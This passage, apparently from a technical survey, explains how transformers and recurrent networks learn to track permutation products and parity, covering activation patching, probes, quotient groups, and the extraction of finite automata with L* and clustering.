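where ε is 0 for an even permutation and 1 for an odd one. The sequence swap, rotation, swap, swap has the parities 1, 0, 1, 1, so its product is odd, just as the string 1011 is odd. Once a network has sorted its inputs into even and odd permutations, tracking the parity of their product is the ordinary parity task.

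### Classes of states and quotients

Parity sorts the six orders of three objects into two classes of three. Tracking the position of one object also keeps part of the state. If the objects are A, B and C, tracking C gives three classes of two, because A and B can fill the other two places in either order.

A machine can update either record one step at a time, because an odd permutation flips the parity and every permutation determines where an object in C's current place goes next. Pairwise merging, though, works only for parity. A network that has the parities of two adjacent blocks can add them. But suppose it has recorded only where each block takes an object that starts in place 3. If the first block moves C from place 3 to place 1, the network needs the second block's effect on an object in place 1, which it has not recorded.

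Group theory describes both cases. A subgroup H is a subset that is itself a group, and its right cosets are the classes Hq = {hq : h in H}, each the same size as H. For parity, H contains the even permutations. For the position of C, it contains the identity and the swap of A with B, since neither affects where a later permutation q takes C. Right cosets always allow step-by-step updates, because (Hq)x = H(qx). They allow merging only if H is normal, meaning that Hq = qH for every q. The cosets of a normal subgroup form a group, called the quotient. Zhang and Li prove that any exact summary of the state that supports step-by-step updates sorts the states into right cosets, and that any that supports merging uses a normal subgroup.

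With four objects, parity splits the 24 permutations into two classes of 12, but a finer quotient also exists. Objects A, B, C and D can be paired in three ways: AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Every permutation of the objects also permutes these three pairings. The identity and the three double swaps, such as swapping A with B and C with D, leave all three pairings unchanged. These four permutations form a normal subgroup called V₄. The quotient by V₄ has six classes of four permutations, and the classes combine exactly as the elements of S₃ do. Even permutations either leave the pairings in place or rotate them, so the 12 permutations in A₄ fall into three classes of four, which combine by addition modulo 3.

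### Signatures of different methods

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the running product after each permutation in a sequence of 100 permutations of either three or five objects. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer already trained on ordinary text. The researchers generated a million sequences and used 900,000 for training.

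Li and colleagues compared the trained networks with four idealised methods. First, a network could process one permutation per layer. Second, it could find the whole answer in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects. Third, it could merge the products of adjacent blocks in pairs, as it would merge the parities of blocks of bits. Fourth, it could find the parity of the product in a few layers and then get the remaining information by merging. They had not seen anyone propose this fourth method before.

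To tell the methods apart, they changed the first permutation of a sequence so that the final state was different. They then ran the network on the changed sequence but restored the original activations at one layer, for all positions from the start up to a chosen point. They measured the effect as

effect = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed),

where D is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the changed answer. An effect of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original answer, and 0 means that it did nothing.

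The methods differ in how many positions the experimenter has to restore. Here are the minimums for a sequence of eight permutations, assuming the fixed-depth method needs two layers.

| Method | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permutation per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fixed number of layers | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Pairwise merging | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

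In pairwise merging, information about the first permutation reaches position 8 through positions 2 and 4. After layer 1, the product that includes this permutation is at position 2, so restoring position 1 alone has no effect. After layer 2, it is at position 4.

For the parity-first method, the pattern depends on the inputs. If the original and changed answers have the same parity, the pattern looks like the one for merging. If the parities differ, the last position already holds the wrong parity after the early layers. Restoring earlier positions can correct the rest of the state but not the parity, so the effect is partial. Averaged over both kinds of input, the patching map has a middle region with an effect of about one half.

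Probes should also help distinguish the two methods. With merging, the longest prefix on which a probe for the state succeeds should double at each layer. In a 100-element sequence, the probe should therefore succeed on about 16 per cent of the prefixes after four layers, 64 per cent after six and all of them after seven. With the parity-first method, a probe for the parity should also reach full accuracy in the early layers, at every prefix length.

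### What the networks learned

The networks that learned the task fell into two groups, one with the signatures of merging and the other with those of the parity-first method. Li and colleagues found no sign of the other two methods. Patching and probing gave the same classification for every network. Changing only the order of the training data could move a network from one group to the other.

In the parity-first networks for three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the right state a probability of one third. One would expect this if only the parity were available, because three states share each parity. In the middle region of the patching map, the networks gave answers with the wrong parity, as predicted.

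In the merging networks, no linear probe could read the parity before the final layer, and in some networks none could read it there either. A network that outputs the exact state must encode the parity in some form, but the encoding need not be linear. For example, if six states lie at the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd states alternating, a linear output layer can distinguish all six, but no linear probe can separate the even states from the odd ones.

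The parity-first networks for three objects arranged the six states as a triangular prism in their final layers. One direction separated the even states from the odd ones, and the other two separated three pairs, each with one even and one odd state. The pairs differed between networks. S₃ has no quotient with three classes, so when a network combines two blocks, it cannot find the resulting pair from the blocks' pairs alone and also needs their parities. This dependence may help explain why the second part of the method appeared brittle to Li and colleagues, who suspect that it relies partly on heuristics or memorisation.

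They also found attention heads in the early layers of parity-first networks that attended almost exclusively to odd permutations. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. With three objects, the two highest scores in a parity-first network were 90 and 86 per cent, while no head in a merging network scored above 3.3 per cent. With five objects, the highest score was 84 per cent in a parity-first network and 5.9 per cent in a merging network. Some heads responded to odd permutations only in a particular part of the sequence, such as the middle or the end.

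These heads resemble the first head in the four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, which gives ones far more weight than zeros to help count the ones. However, an attention map does not show what later layers do with the result, and attention alone cannot produce a count.

In the later layers of merging networks, the strongest attention connections formed a tree that covered wider and wider stretches of the sequence. The tree had redundant and crossing branches. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap, because the network computes an answer for every position at once.

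They describe the signatures as "necessary, but not sufficient" for the corresponding method, and expect the real mechanisms to be more complex and to depend on other features of the input. Changing only the first permutation shows how information travels from the start of the sequence to the end, but not how the network combines two blocks. Another test deleted the activations at one position at a time across the rest of the sequence. Every position mattered in the early layers, and the positions that mattered were further and further apart in later layers, which also fits merging. The results are strong evidence against the network processing one permutation per layer, but they do not establish that it multiplies permutations at every branch of the tree.

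### Learning curves and cutoff lengths

The two groups already differed early in training. Merging networks improved on parity and the exact state together, starting with short prefixes. Parity-first networks got the parity right along the entire 100-element sequence before they began to get the exact state right on longer and longer prefixes.

Some networks may learn parity first because it reduces the loss quickly. Counting odd permutations removes one bit of uncertainty about the answer at every position, whereas a network that merges blocks of permutations has to get each combination right before it benefits on long prefixes.

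Li and colleagues recorded the sequence length at which each network's accuracy first fell below 98 per cent. Fully trained networks stayed accurate up to about the training length and then got worse quickly. In merging networks, accuracy on parity and on the exact state fell below the threshold at the same length, while in parity-first networks accuracy on parity stayed above it at much greater lengths than accuracy on the exact state. Merging networks tended to generalise better to longer sequences.

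Zhang and Li repeated this training on three objects with smaller and shallower networks. After 10,000 steps, the accuracy of a Pythia-70M network trained from scratch fell below 98 per cent at position 9 for the exact state and at position 91 for parity. In a pretrained copy, both accuracies fell below 98 per cent at position 8, and parity accuracy from there on was 53 per cent, close to guessing.

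They also varied the number of layers. The median position at which exact accuracy fell below 98 per cent was 6.5 with three layers, 9 with four, 15 with seven and 39 with twelve. Perfect merging covers 8 permutations with three layers and 128 with seven, so the deeper networks were far from using all their layers for merging.

### Steering a network towards one method

Architecture and starting weights affected which method a model learned more than its size did. GPT-2 models of all sizes split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models that had trained on ordinary text mostly learned merging, while those that started from random weights mostly learned the parity-first method. The result for random weights may depend on the details of training. Zhang and Li trained Pythia-160M from random weights three times and got only one parity-first network. They drew new sequences throughout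 training, whereas Li and colleagues went through a fixed set 20 times.

Li and colleagues could also influence which method a network learned. Networks trained first to output only the parity of the product went on to learn the parity-first method. This included pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn merging. An extra training signal that made an early layer encode the parity had the same effect.

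Another intermediate task led the networks to learn merging every time. The researchers generated documents whose words were the six permutations of three objects. Each document favoured certain permutations, depending on its topics. The researchers trained networks from random weights to predict the next word of these documents, then trained them to track permutations. Training networks first to predict completely random permutations did not affect which method they learned, so the structure of the documents mattered.

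Gradually increasing the sequence length did not favour either method. After training on the first 25 positions, all five networks tested this way got both parity and state right. The two that learned merging also handled 50 positions without further training, but the three that learned parity first did not.

In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li attributes the weaker generalisation of parity-first networks to their reliance on a heuristic. In Li's view, a heuristic that a model uses early in training tends to become part of its mechanism. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they do not separate the effect of the heuristic from the effects of other differences between the networks.

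The conference version of *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* adds a test in plain English, with instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3". Again, the answer appeared to come from merging. But this time the pretrained Pythia model showed the parity-first signature, while the one trained from scratch looked more like a merging network. A preference for one method on abstract symbols therefore does not carry over to the same task in words.

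*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* finds that ordinary language models track changes in a text by collecting the relevant information at the last token, without building up the state token by token or layer by layer. Like Li and colleagues, it finds no step-by-step simulation, but it does not establish that the models combine changes through a tree of merges, since information can be collected at one token without one.

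### Networks that keep only the class

Zhang and Li mostly studied smaller transformers, with four layers and about three million parameters. Each input was a sequence of 100 random elements of a group, and the networks again had to give every running product. The networks got the exact state right for only the first few positions, after which their accuracy levelled off at a value that depended on the group.

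The value follows from the size of the classes. Suppose a network identifies the class of the current state but has no information about which of its f members is correct. If all members are equally likely, the network picks the right one with probability 1/f, so

exact accuracy = class accuracy / f.

With four objects, 12 of the 24 states are even and 12 are odd. A network that gets only the parity right should therefore have an exact accuracy of 1/12, or 8.33 per cent, compared with 1/24, or 4.17 per cent, without the parity.

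Zhang and Li trained one such network for five million updates, on more than a billion sequences. At positions 17 to 100, it got the parity right 99.67 per cent of the time, but when it did, it got the exact state right only 8.28 per cent of the time. The network had not learned the finer quotient based on pairings either. Each parity allows three of the quotient's six classes, so guessing from parity alone would be right one third of the time, and the network's accuracy on these classes never exceeded 34.1 per cent during training. After the full five million updates, it tracked the exact state reliably for only nine positions.

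The prediction held for other groups too. The table gives results for one network per group, each selected for a class accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent, and for a control, Z₈, in which every class contains a single state.

| Group | States | Classes | Predicted exact accuracy | Measured exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₃ | 6 | 2 | 33.33% | 33.35% |
| A₄ | 12 | 3 | 25.00% | 24.98% |
| S₄ | 24 | 2 | 8.33% | 8.34% |
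| S₅ | 120 | 2 | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| Z₈ | 8 | 8 | 100% | 99.26% |

Class accuracy on S₅ varied between runs, from 79 to nearly 100 per cent, but the ratio of exact to class accuracy stayed close to 1/60.

Parity cannot explain the result for A₄, which contains only even permutations. The network identified the right class 99.96 per cent of the time, which amounts to keeping a running total modulo 3. Confident guesses could also give the exact state one time in four, so Zhang and Li examined the network's probabilities. It gave almost the same probability to each of the four states in the right class, and only 0.05 per cent to all other states together.

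Another group with 24 elements, SL(2,3), also has three classes, but each contains eight states. Exact accuracy on this group was 12.49 per cent, close to 1/8, so the accuracy level depends on the number of states per class, not the number of classes.

Zhang and Li also trained linear probes on the activations of the networks for A₄, S₄ and SL(2,3). The probes could identify the class, but did little better than chance at identifying the member within it. A nonlinear probe might find more, although nothing in the networks' outputs suggests it would.

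The errors at the start of a sequence had a different cause. At position 2, the networks for A₄ and Z₈ got every pair of inputs right except those that repeated a non-identity element. All of these errors occurred because, without a start token, the output cannot change along an opening run of identical inputs, as in Bhattamishra and colleagues' proof about parity.

### What survives when the order is ignored

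A head that attends evenly to all positions captures how often each permutation occurs, but not the order in which they occur. Zhang and Li work out which properties of the product these counts determine.

Consider the sequences x, y, z and x, z, y. They contain the same elements, so a model that ignores order gives the same output for both. Their products are related by

xyz = (xzy) · y⁻¹z⁻¹yz,

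where the last factor is a commutator. If y and z can change places without affecting the product, the commutator is the neutral element. Otherwise it is not, as when swapping A with B and then B with C gives one rotation and the reverse order gives the other.

Since x can be any element, the model must give the same output for any state g and for g followed by any commutator. With four objects, the commutators generate all 12 even permutations, so a model that ignores order can reliably determine only those properties of the product that depend on parity alone. For A₄, the commutators generate the four permutations in V₄, which leaves the three classes in the table. For A₅, they generate the whole group, which leaves only one class, so there is nothing to track. This fits the transformers' failure to do better than guessing.

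The proof covers sequences of at least three elements. It concerns properties that the model must get right every time, and some sets of counts do make certain products more likely. If all the inputs are the neutral element, for example, the product is certain. Zhang and Li prove that this advantage disappears as sequences get longer. For random inputs from a finite group, the best possible exact accuracy of a model that ignores order exceeds 1/f by at most

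(1 − 1/f) · √((t + 3)/2ᵗ⁺¹)

after t elements. For four objects and t = 17, this is 0.8 percentage points, and they estimate the actual advantage at only 0.07 points. The network's 8.28 per cent is thus about as good as any method could do on long sequences without using the order.

Zhang and Li tested whether the networks ignore order by shuffling the earlier inputs to 28 trained networks. Shuffling barely changed the outputs at positions beyond those the networks tracked exactly. This is consistent with the networks counting, although other computations can also be insensitive to order.

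Transformers trained under other conditions can track more than parity. When the inputs were all odd permutations of four objects, one network learned the quotient with six classes, in which the order of composition matters. It identified the class almost perfectly up to position 20, but its accuracy fell to 72 per cent by position 100. When it got the class right, it got the exact state right 25 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing among the four states in a class.

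Zhang and Li also asked why further training does not separate the members of a class, even though every training example supplies the exact state. They compared gradients from examples with the same class but different members. At position 40, these gradients almost cancelled. Their sum was only 0.8 to 3.3 per cent of what it would have been if they had all pointed the same way. But altering the gradients did not extend the range of exact tracking, so cancellation may accompany the problem without causing it.

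### Recurrent networks that follow single objects

A recurrent network updates its state one input at a time, so its classes need not come from a normal subgroup. During the training of LSTMs and GRUs, two types of recurrent network, Zhang and Li found classes that did not come from one.

The researchers identified the classes from the errors. If the true state is q and the network outputs a wrong state p in the correct class Hq, then p = hq for some h in H, so pq⁻¹ is in H. They calculated pq⁻¹ for every error and compared the results with all 156 subgroups of S₅. They also required the exact accuracy to be close to 1/|H|.

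Three GRUs trained on five objects went through the same stages.

| What the network tracked | Classes | States per class | Predicted exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 60 | 1.7% |
| Parity and the position of one object | 10 | 12 | 8.3% |
| Parity and the positions of two objects | 40 | 3 | 33.3% |

Two of them later tracked the full state with more than 99 per cent accuracy, while the third stayed at the last stage in the table. One LSTM learned to track the state exactly without an observed parity stage.

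The difference from transformers is clearest for A₅, whose only normal subgroups are the whole group and the neutral element by itself. A transformer limited to quotients therefore has no intermediate stage. All six recurrent networks that learned A₅ first tracked the positions of two objects, which divides the states into 20 classes of three, and then reached nearly perfect accuracy, though one later lost that accuracy.

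Zhang and Li found no classes of this kind in ordinary transformers, even in 7,430 evaluations of five networks during training on S₅. Either merging or counting would explain this, since merging needs a normal subgroup and counting loses the order. Zhang and Li do not claim that transformers are incapable of forming such classes. When they fed the last layer's output at each position back into the first layer at the next position, one transformer trained on S₄ went through a stage with such classes. It did so again when retrained from the same starting weights, but two others with different starting weights did not. Recurrence does not guarantee such a stage, because GRUs trained on S₅ at a higher learning rate stayed at parity.

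Zhang and Li confirmed that the networks use these classes by swapping parts of the hidden state between runs on A₅. They chose the parts by averaging the hidden vectors for each of the 20 classes and taking the few directions in which the averages differed most. They made the swap at position 50 and checked the answers to the remaining 50 inputs.

In all six networks, 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of the later answers followed the class from the other run, updated by the new inputs. When the researchers swapped everything except these directions, 89.1 to 99.9 per cent followed the original class. In the two networks tested this way, random vectors of the same size had almost no effect beyond chance.

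Four networks needed only three directions. In these networks, the 20 average vectors lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each input rotated the dodecahedron onto itself. The other two networks used seven directions, which split into a group of three and a group of four. Swapping either group alone transferred the class in about 16 to 21 per cent of cases, but swapping both transferred it in more than 99 per cent.

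### A smaller automaton than the one in training

The automaton in the implementation criterion can be smaller than the one that produced the training labels. For any subgroup H, the right cosets form the states of such a machine, with H as the start state and the transition function

δ(Hq, x) = Hqx.

With four objects and H = A₄, this machine has two states instead of 24. It is the parity automaton, with odd permutations in place of ones and even permutations in place of zeros. A network can therefore track parity almost perfectly even when its exact accuracy on the task it was trained on is only 8 per cent.

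The swaps are direct evidence that the recurrent networks use a smaller automaton, because the swapped components determine the current class and later inputs update that class by the correct transitions. For the transformers, the evidence comes mainly from their outputs and from probes. The outputs match the smaller automaton at the tested positions, but the transformers may compute each class afresh from the whole input, for instance by counting. In transformers trained on the symmetries of a square, the match also weakened beyond the 100 positions used in training, where accuracy on both the class and the exact state declined.

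The automaton a network learns depends on its training inputs as well as its architecture. The symmetries of a square form a group with eight elements. When Zhang and Li trained three-layer transformers on random sequences of all eight, the networks usually learned only the class, and their exact accuracy was about half their class accuracy. When the inputs were limited to a quarter-turn and one reflection, networks with the same architecture tracked all eight states with more than 99 per cent accuracy. With only these two inputs, the parities of three counts determine the state at any given position: the number of quarter-turns, the number of reflections and the number of reflections at even positions. The networks could therefore compute the full state by solving several parity problems at once.

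Plain parity has no useful smaller version. The only subgroups of Z₂ are Z₂ itself and the trivial subgroup, so any smaller automaton has a single state and gives the same answer for every string.

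## Recovering an automaton by asking the network questions

Zhang and Li could identify the smaller automaton that a network followed because they knew the group and could compare the network's errors with the group's subgroups. Another method, which needs no list of candidates, runs the network on chosen strings, records the answers and builds the smallest automaton that fits them. Researchers have used this method to recover the two-state parity machine from transformers, including some that do no better than guessing on long strings.

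### The L* algorithm

The method uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown regular language from a "teacher", which can be anything that answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, L* submits a string and the teacher answers whether it is in the language. In an equivalence query, L* submits an automaton and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

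L* stores the answers in an observation table. Prefixes label the rows, suffixes label the columns, and each cell holds the answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. The table has a row for every prefix in a main set, S, and for every string formed by adding one symbol to a prefix in S. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state, because no suffix tried so far distinguishes them.

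The table must meet two conditions before L* can turn it into an automaton.

- It is closed if the row of every extended prefix matches the row of some prefix in S. Otherwise a transition would lead to a state that the automaton does not have, so L* adds the extended prefix to S.
- It is consistent if any two prefixes in S with identical rows still have identical rows after the same symbol is added to both. Otherwise one state would need two different transitions for the same symbol, so L* adds a suffix that separates the two prefixes.

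Each distinct row of S then becomes a state, and the row of the empty string ε is the start state. Reading the symbol a in the state of prefix s leads to the state of sa. If the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes to S and completes the table again.

*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) traces this procedure to the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two prefixes are equivalent if, for every suffix, appending it to either prefix gives the same answer. A language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and these classes are the states of its smallest automaton. L* finds the classes by collecting one prefix for each and enough suffixes to separate them.

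### Parity in five queries

Suppose the teacher answers 1 for strings with an odd number of ones and 0 for all others. At the start, ε is the only prefix in S and the only suffix. Three membership queries give 0 for ε, 0 for the string 0, and 1 for the string 1. The row for the string 1 matches no row in S, so the table is not closed. L* adds 1 to S and queries its two extensions, 10 and 11.

| Prefix | In S | Answer with suffix ε | State |
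|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 0 | even |
| 1 | yes | 1 | odd |
| 0 | no | 0 | even |
| 10 | no | 1 | odd |
| 11 | no | 0 | even |

Every extension now matches a prefix in S, so the table is closed. It is also consistent, because the two prefixes in S have different rows. The rows for 0 and 1 give the transitions from "even", and those for 10 and 11 give the transitions from "odd". This produces the parity automaton after five queries on strings of at most two bits. Only the equivalence query tests whether the automaton matches the network on longer strings.

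Consistency matters for languages in which several states share an answer. One example is the language of strings whose number of ones is divisible by three. L* first proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without ones, and the teacher may return 111 as a counterexample. Once 1, 11 and 111 are in S, the prefixes 1 and 11 have the same row, because neither string is in the language. But adding a 1 to each gives 11 and 111, and only 111 is in the language. L* therefore adds the suffix 1, which separates the two prefixes and produces the third state.

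For a Moore machine, the cells hold output labels instead of yes or no. If the teacher returned the number of ones modulo 3, the prefixes ε, 1 and 11 would have different labels from the start, and L* would need no counterexample.

### A recurrent network as the teacher

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. An equivalence query is much harder, because the network has infinitely many possible hidden vectors and no one can compare them all with a finite automaton.

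*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) separates the requirement that a teacher return only genuine counterexamples from the requirement that it confirm only correct automata. This distinction helps explain what goes wrong when the teacher is a network. Researchers can check every proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no general way to ensure that a confirmed automaton is correct.

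Weiss and colleagues approximate the equivalence query by dividing the space of hidden vectors into regions and treating each region as one state. This gives a second automaton, which they compare with the candidate that L* produced. They search both in parallel, shortest strings first, starting from the empty string. They extend a string by each symbol only if it leads to a region that the search has not yet visited.

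Two kinds of conflict can arise.

- The network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently. The string is then a counterexample.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. The researchers find a suffix on which those two states give different answers, add it to both strings and run the network on the results. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton, they have a counterexample. If it does not, the region is too coarse, and they split it with a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as possible between two groups of points.

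If all hidden vectors for parity started in a single region, the strings ε and 1 would both lead to it, but the proposed automaton puts them in different states, "even" and "odd". The network also classifies them differently, so the researchers would split the region. If 0 and 11 then fell into the region of ε, and 10 into the region of 1, no unvisited region would remain. The search would end and confirm the automaton, having used only the five strings that L* had already submitted.

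To make such early endings less likely, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer, cutting the space along about ten dimensions into up to 1,024 regions. They also supply one accepted and one rejected string as possible counterexamples, so that L* does not stop at a single-state automaton. Even so, they point out that the two automata can agree without either matching the network.

The method worked well on recurrent networks that had learned simple languages. On the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, it recovered every target automaton in under two seconds each. One of these languages requires both the number of zeros and the number of ones to be even, so it combines two parity problems. In 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, the method confirmed the exact target 36 times. In one case it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the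 network poorly.

The search also found errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network trained to recognize email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that this network accepted "25.net" as an address. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

### Clustering the activations

Older methods fix the regions in advance. In the 1990s, Omlin and Giles divided every dimension of the hidden vector into equal intervals. With two intervals per dimension, a vector of 50 entries has 2⁵⁰ possible regions, about a million billion. When Weiss and colleagues tried this on their networks, the automata often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

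Clustering produces far fewer states. The researcher records the hidden vectors for many strings, groups nearby vectors with an algorithm such as k-means, and derives the transitions from how the network moves between groups as it reads each symbol. For the one-number parity network that flips its sign at every 1, two clusters at 1 and −1 would give the right automaton. But the researcher must choose the number of clusters, and nearby vectors can lead to different outputs on later input. On networks trained to recognise balanced brackets, Weiss and colleagues tried up to 100 clusters and recovered automata that were only roughly right, up to a nesting depth of three, while their own method reached a depth of eight.

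Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, cluster the vectors first and split some clusters later. If the same symbol leads from vectors in one cluster to different clusters, a classifier divides that cluster. They applied this method to recurrent networks trained to inflect words, and built machines that do the same task. For Cebuano, the machine was as accurate as one written by experts, but it had 280 states compared with the experts' 30.

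A state found by clustering may merely reflect how the vectors happen to be arranged, whereas L* adds a state only when the network's outputs on actual strings require it.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Adriaensen and Maene applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers, using a version of L* that learns Moore machines. They partitioned the space of residual vectors at the last position, taken after the final normalisation and just before the output layer, instead of the space of a recurrent network's hidden vectors. Normalisation gives all the residual vectors the same length, so they differ only in direction.

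A recurrent network reads its hidden vector at the next step, but no later position in a transformer reads the hidden vector used here, so two prefixes could share the same vector and still get different answers after the same next symbol. The division into regions can therefore mislead the search more easily, but the researchers still run the network on every candidate, so it cannot create a false counterexample.

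The first version of *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (2024) tested one-layer transformers with four heads and vectors of 16 entries. The researchers trained three networks per language, each on 10,000 random strings of 32 symbols, to predict the automaton's state after every symbol. They allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. The table gives the average F1 score of the three networks for each of five languages. F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions.

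| Language | States in the target | States extracted | Score at length 10 | Score at length 100 | Score at length 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only ones | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| length divisible by 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.436 |
| length divisible by 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.264 |
| parity | 2 | 2, time-out, 2 | 0.982 | 0.591 | 0.455 |
| brackets nested at most two deep | 4 | time-out, time-out, 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

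Every extraction that finished returned exactly the target machine. For parity, that happened in two of three runs.

### The right automaton from a network that fails

The parity networks scored only 0.802 even on strings of the training length. A network that was right at the first 19 of 32 positions and guessed at the rest would get about 80 per cent of the states right. On 100-bit strings, the same network would get about 60 per cent right, close to the measured 0.591. The scores are therefore consistent with networks that handle roughly the first 20 bits and then guess, but averages over three networks cannot confirm this.

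On 1000-bit strings the transformers scored 0.455, which is no better than guessing. Adriaensen and Maene also scored how well the extracted machines matched the transformers' outputs, and found 0.610 at length 100 and 0.551 at length 1000. In the two runs that returned the target, this second score equals the transformer's own accuracy, because the extracted machine always gives the correct answer. The averages are a little higher than the transformers' own scores, perhaps because of the large machine left by the run that timed out.

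A network that fails on longer strings can still yield the right automaton because of the order of the search. L* needs only five strings of at most two bits to propose the parity machine. The equivalence query then starts with the shortest strings and stops extending a string once it reaches a region already visited. If the network is right on short strings, there is no conflict with the proposal at those lengths, and the query confirms the automaton if it runs out of new regions before it reaches the length at which the network fails.

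The same effect is clearer in the two languages that depend only on length. The networks trained on them made no errors on the training strings, and all six extractions returned the target automaton, but the scores fell steeply at length 100.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer of fixed size with fixed weights cannot compute parity at every input length. The extracted automaton can, so it cannot exactly describe any of these networks.

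The search can also time out on a network that scores almost perfectly on random strings, as it did for two of the three networks for nested brackets. One such network confused the states from position 13 of the alternating string 0101…, where 0 opens a bracket and 1 closes it. Random strings rarely alternate for that long and soon break the rules of the language, so the test set hardly ever triggers this error. A systematic search is more likely to find it, and L* then has to add states to account for it.

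### Testing longer strings

An obvious remedy is to include long random strings in the equivalence query. If a network guesses on 100-bit strings, each such string has an even chance of being a counterexample to the parity automaton. A query with ten of them would fail to find a counterexample only about once in 1,000 attempts.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, base their equivalence queries on random samples and need no access to activations. For the i-th query they draw

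n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

samples, where ε is here the tolerated rate of disagreement. The probability that they ever confirm an automaton with a higher rate is then at most δ. With both set to 0.05, the first query needs 74 samples. But the guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the samples come. If all of them have at most 20 bits, a parity network that fails from the 21st bit onwards passes every time.

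Long counterexamples can also make the automaton too large. A 100-bit counterexample adds up to 100 prefixes to the table, and where the network's answers are unreliable, no small automaton reproduces them. L* treats every answer as correct, so it keeps adding states to reproduce the errors. Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the automaton very large without making it generalise well, so they always return the shortest one available. When they applied their method to networks that had not learned the intended language, it found several misclassified strings, built a large automaton and ran out of time.

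A faithful automaton for such a parity network would have to be large, because it would need to track position as well as parity to represent where the network stops being reliable, and then reproduce the network's behavior after that point. One of the three parity runs may have timed out because an error appeared early enough for the search to find it.

A search can miss a network's failures for reasons other than string length. da Silva and Yovine examined a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, using an earlier procedure that recovers grammars for nested structures. That procedure assumes that every unbalanced string is outside the language and never runs the network on one. It returned the two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. When the researchers ran the network on the 78 unbalanced cases that had come up during the extraction, it accepted 33 of them. When they let the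 learner use such answers, the network accepted unbalanced strings in 9,535 of 12,001 queries, some of which may have repeated a string. The grammar was right for balanced strings, but the network had not learned to reject unbalanced ones.

### Garbage states

In other cases, the extracted machine accurately describes the network but not the language. Many automata have a garbage state, from which no continuation can lead to acceptance. For the language whose strings are repetitions of 01, the string 00 leads to such a state because no string in the language begins with 00.

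Adriaensen and Maene repeated the training set-up of Bhattamishra and colleagues, in which networks are trained only on strings from the language and output the symbols that could come next. No training string enters the garbage state, so the data don't determine what the network should do there. For the repetitions of 01, all three extractions gave a machine with two states instead of three. This machine stays in its current state after an illegal symbol.

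The usual score does not show the difference, because it counts a string as correctly rejected once the network has marked a symbol as illegal, whatever the network predicts afterwards. The networks were perfect by that measure on random strings of 100 symbols. When every prediction was judged, they scored only 0.045 against the target machine, while a rule that labels every symbol legal scored 0.023. They scored 1.000 against the extracted two-state machine, so the extraction had recovered the language the networks had learned.

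Parity has no garbage state, because any string can still end up with an odd number of ones. Training on odd strings alone also covers even ones, which occur as their prefixes. However, a high score on parity can be misleading. At length 100, the extracted machines scored 0.928 at describing the networks' predictions. Declaring every symbol legal, including the end marker, scores 0.933 against the target, because 0 and 1 are always legal.

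### Extraction through a recurrent copy

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) doubt that a transformer has states to divide up. They argue that it processes all symbols at once, so no function maps the representation of one prefix to that of the next. The same symbol also gets a different embedding at each position. They call this non-determinism, although a trained transformer always gives the same answer for the same string. They are describing dependence on position, which an automaton can represent with additional states.

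One way to extract an automaton from a transformer is to train a recurrent network to copy it, then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the copy. The copy learns to give the same answers as the transformer and to end with a hidden vector close to the transformer's final representation of the string. On one Tomita grammar, matching the vectors as well as the answers raised the agreement between the extracted automaton and the transformer from 0.51 to 0.76.

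The results for parity are hard to interpret.

| Comparison on parity | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Transformer and correct answers | 0.5013 |
| Transformer and recurrent copy | 0.4994 |
| Transformer and extracted automaton | 0.9963 |

The automaton was extracted from the copy, but it matches the transformer almost perfectly, while the copy matches the transformer only half the time. If all three figures refer to the same strings, the automaton must differ from the copy on about half of them, so it does not represent the copy faithfully. Perhaps the transformer's output was the same for nearly every string and the extraction stopped at a one-state automaton, which would predict that output well without tracking parity.

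Finding states in the copy also does not show that the transformer had any, because the copy is a recurrent network, which updates a hidden vector by design. Zhang, Wei and Sun acknowledge that the transitions are a simulation. They found automata with around 30 states for some languages that transformers learned poorly, and took the size as a sign of memorisation. Errors in the copy could also have enlarged these automata.

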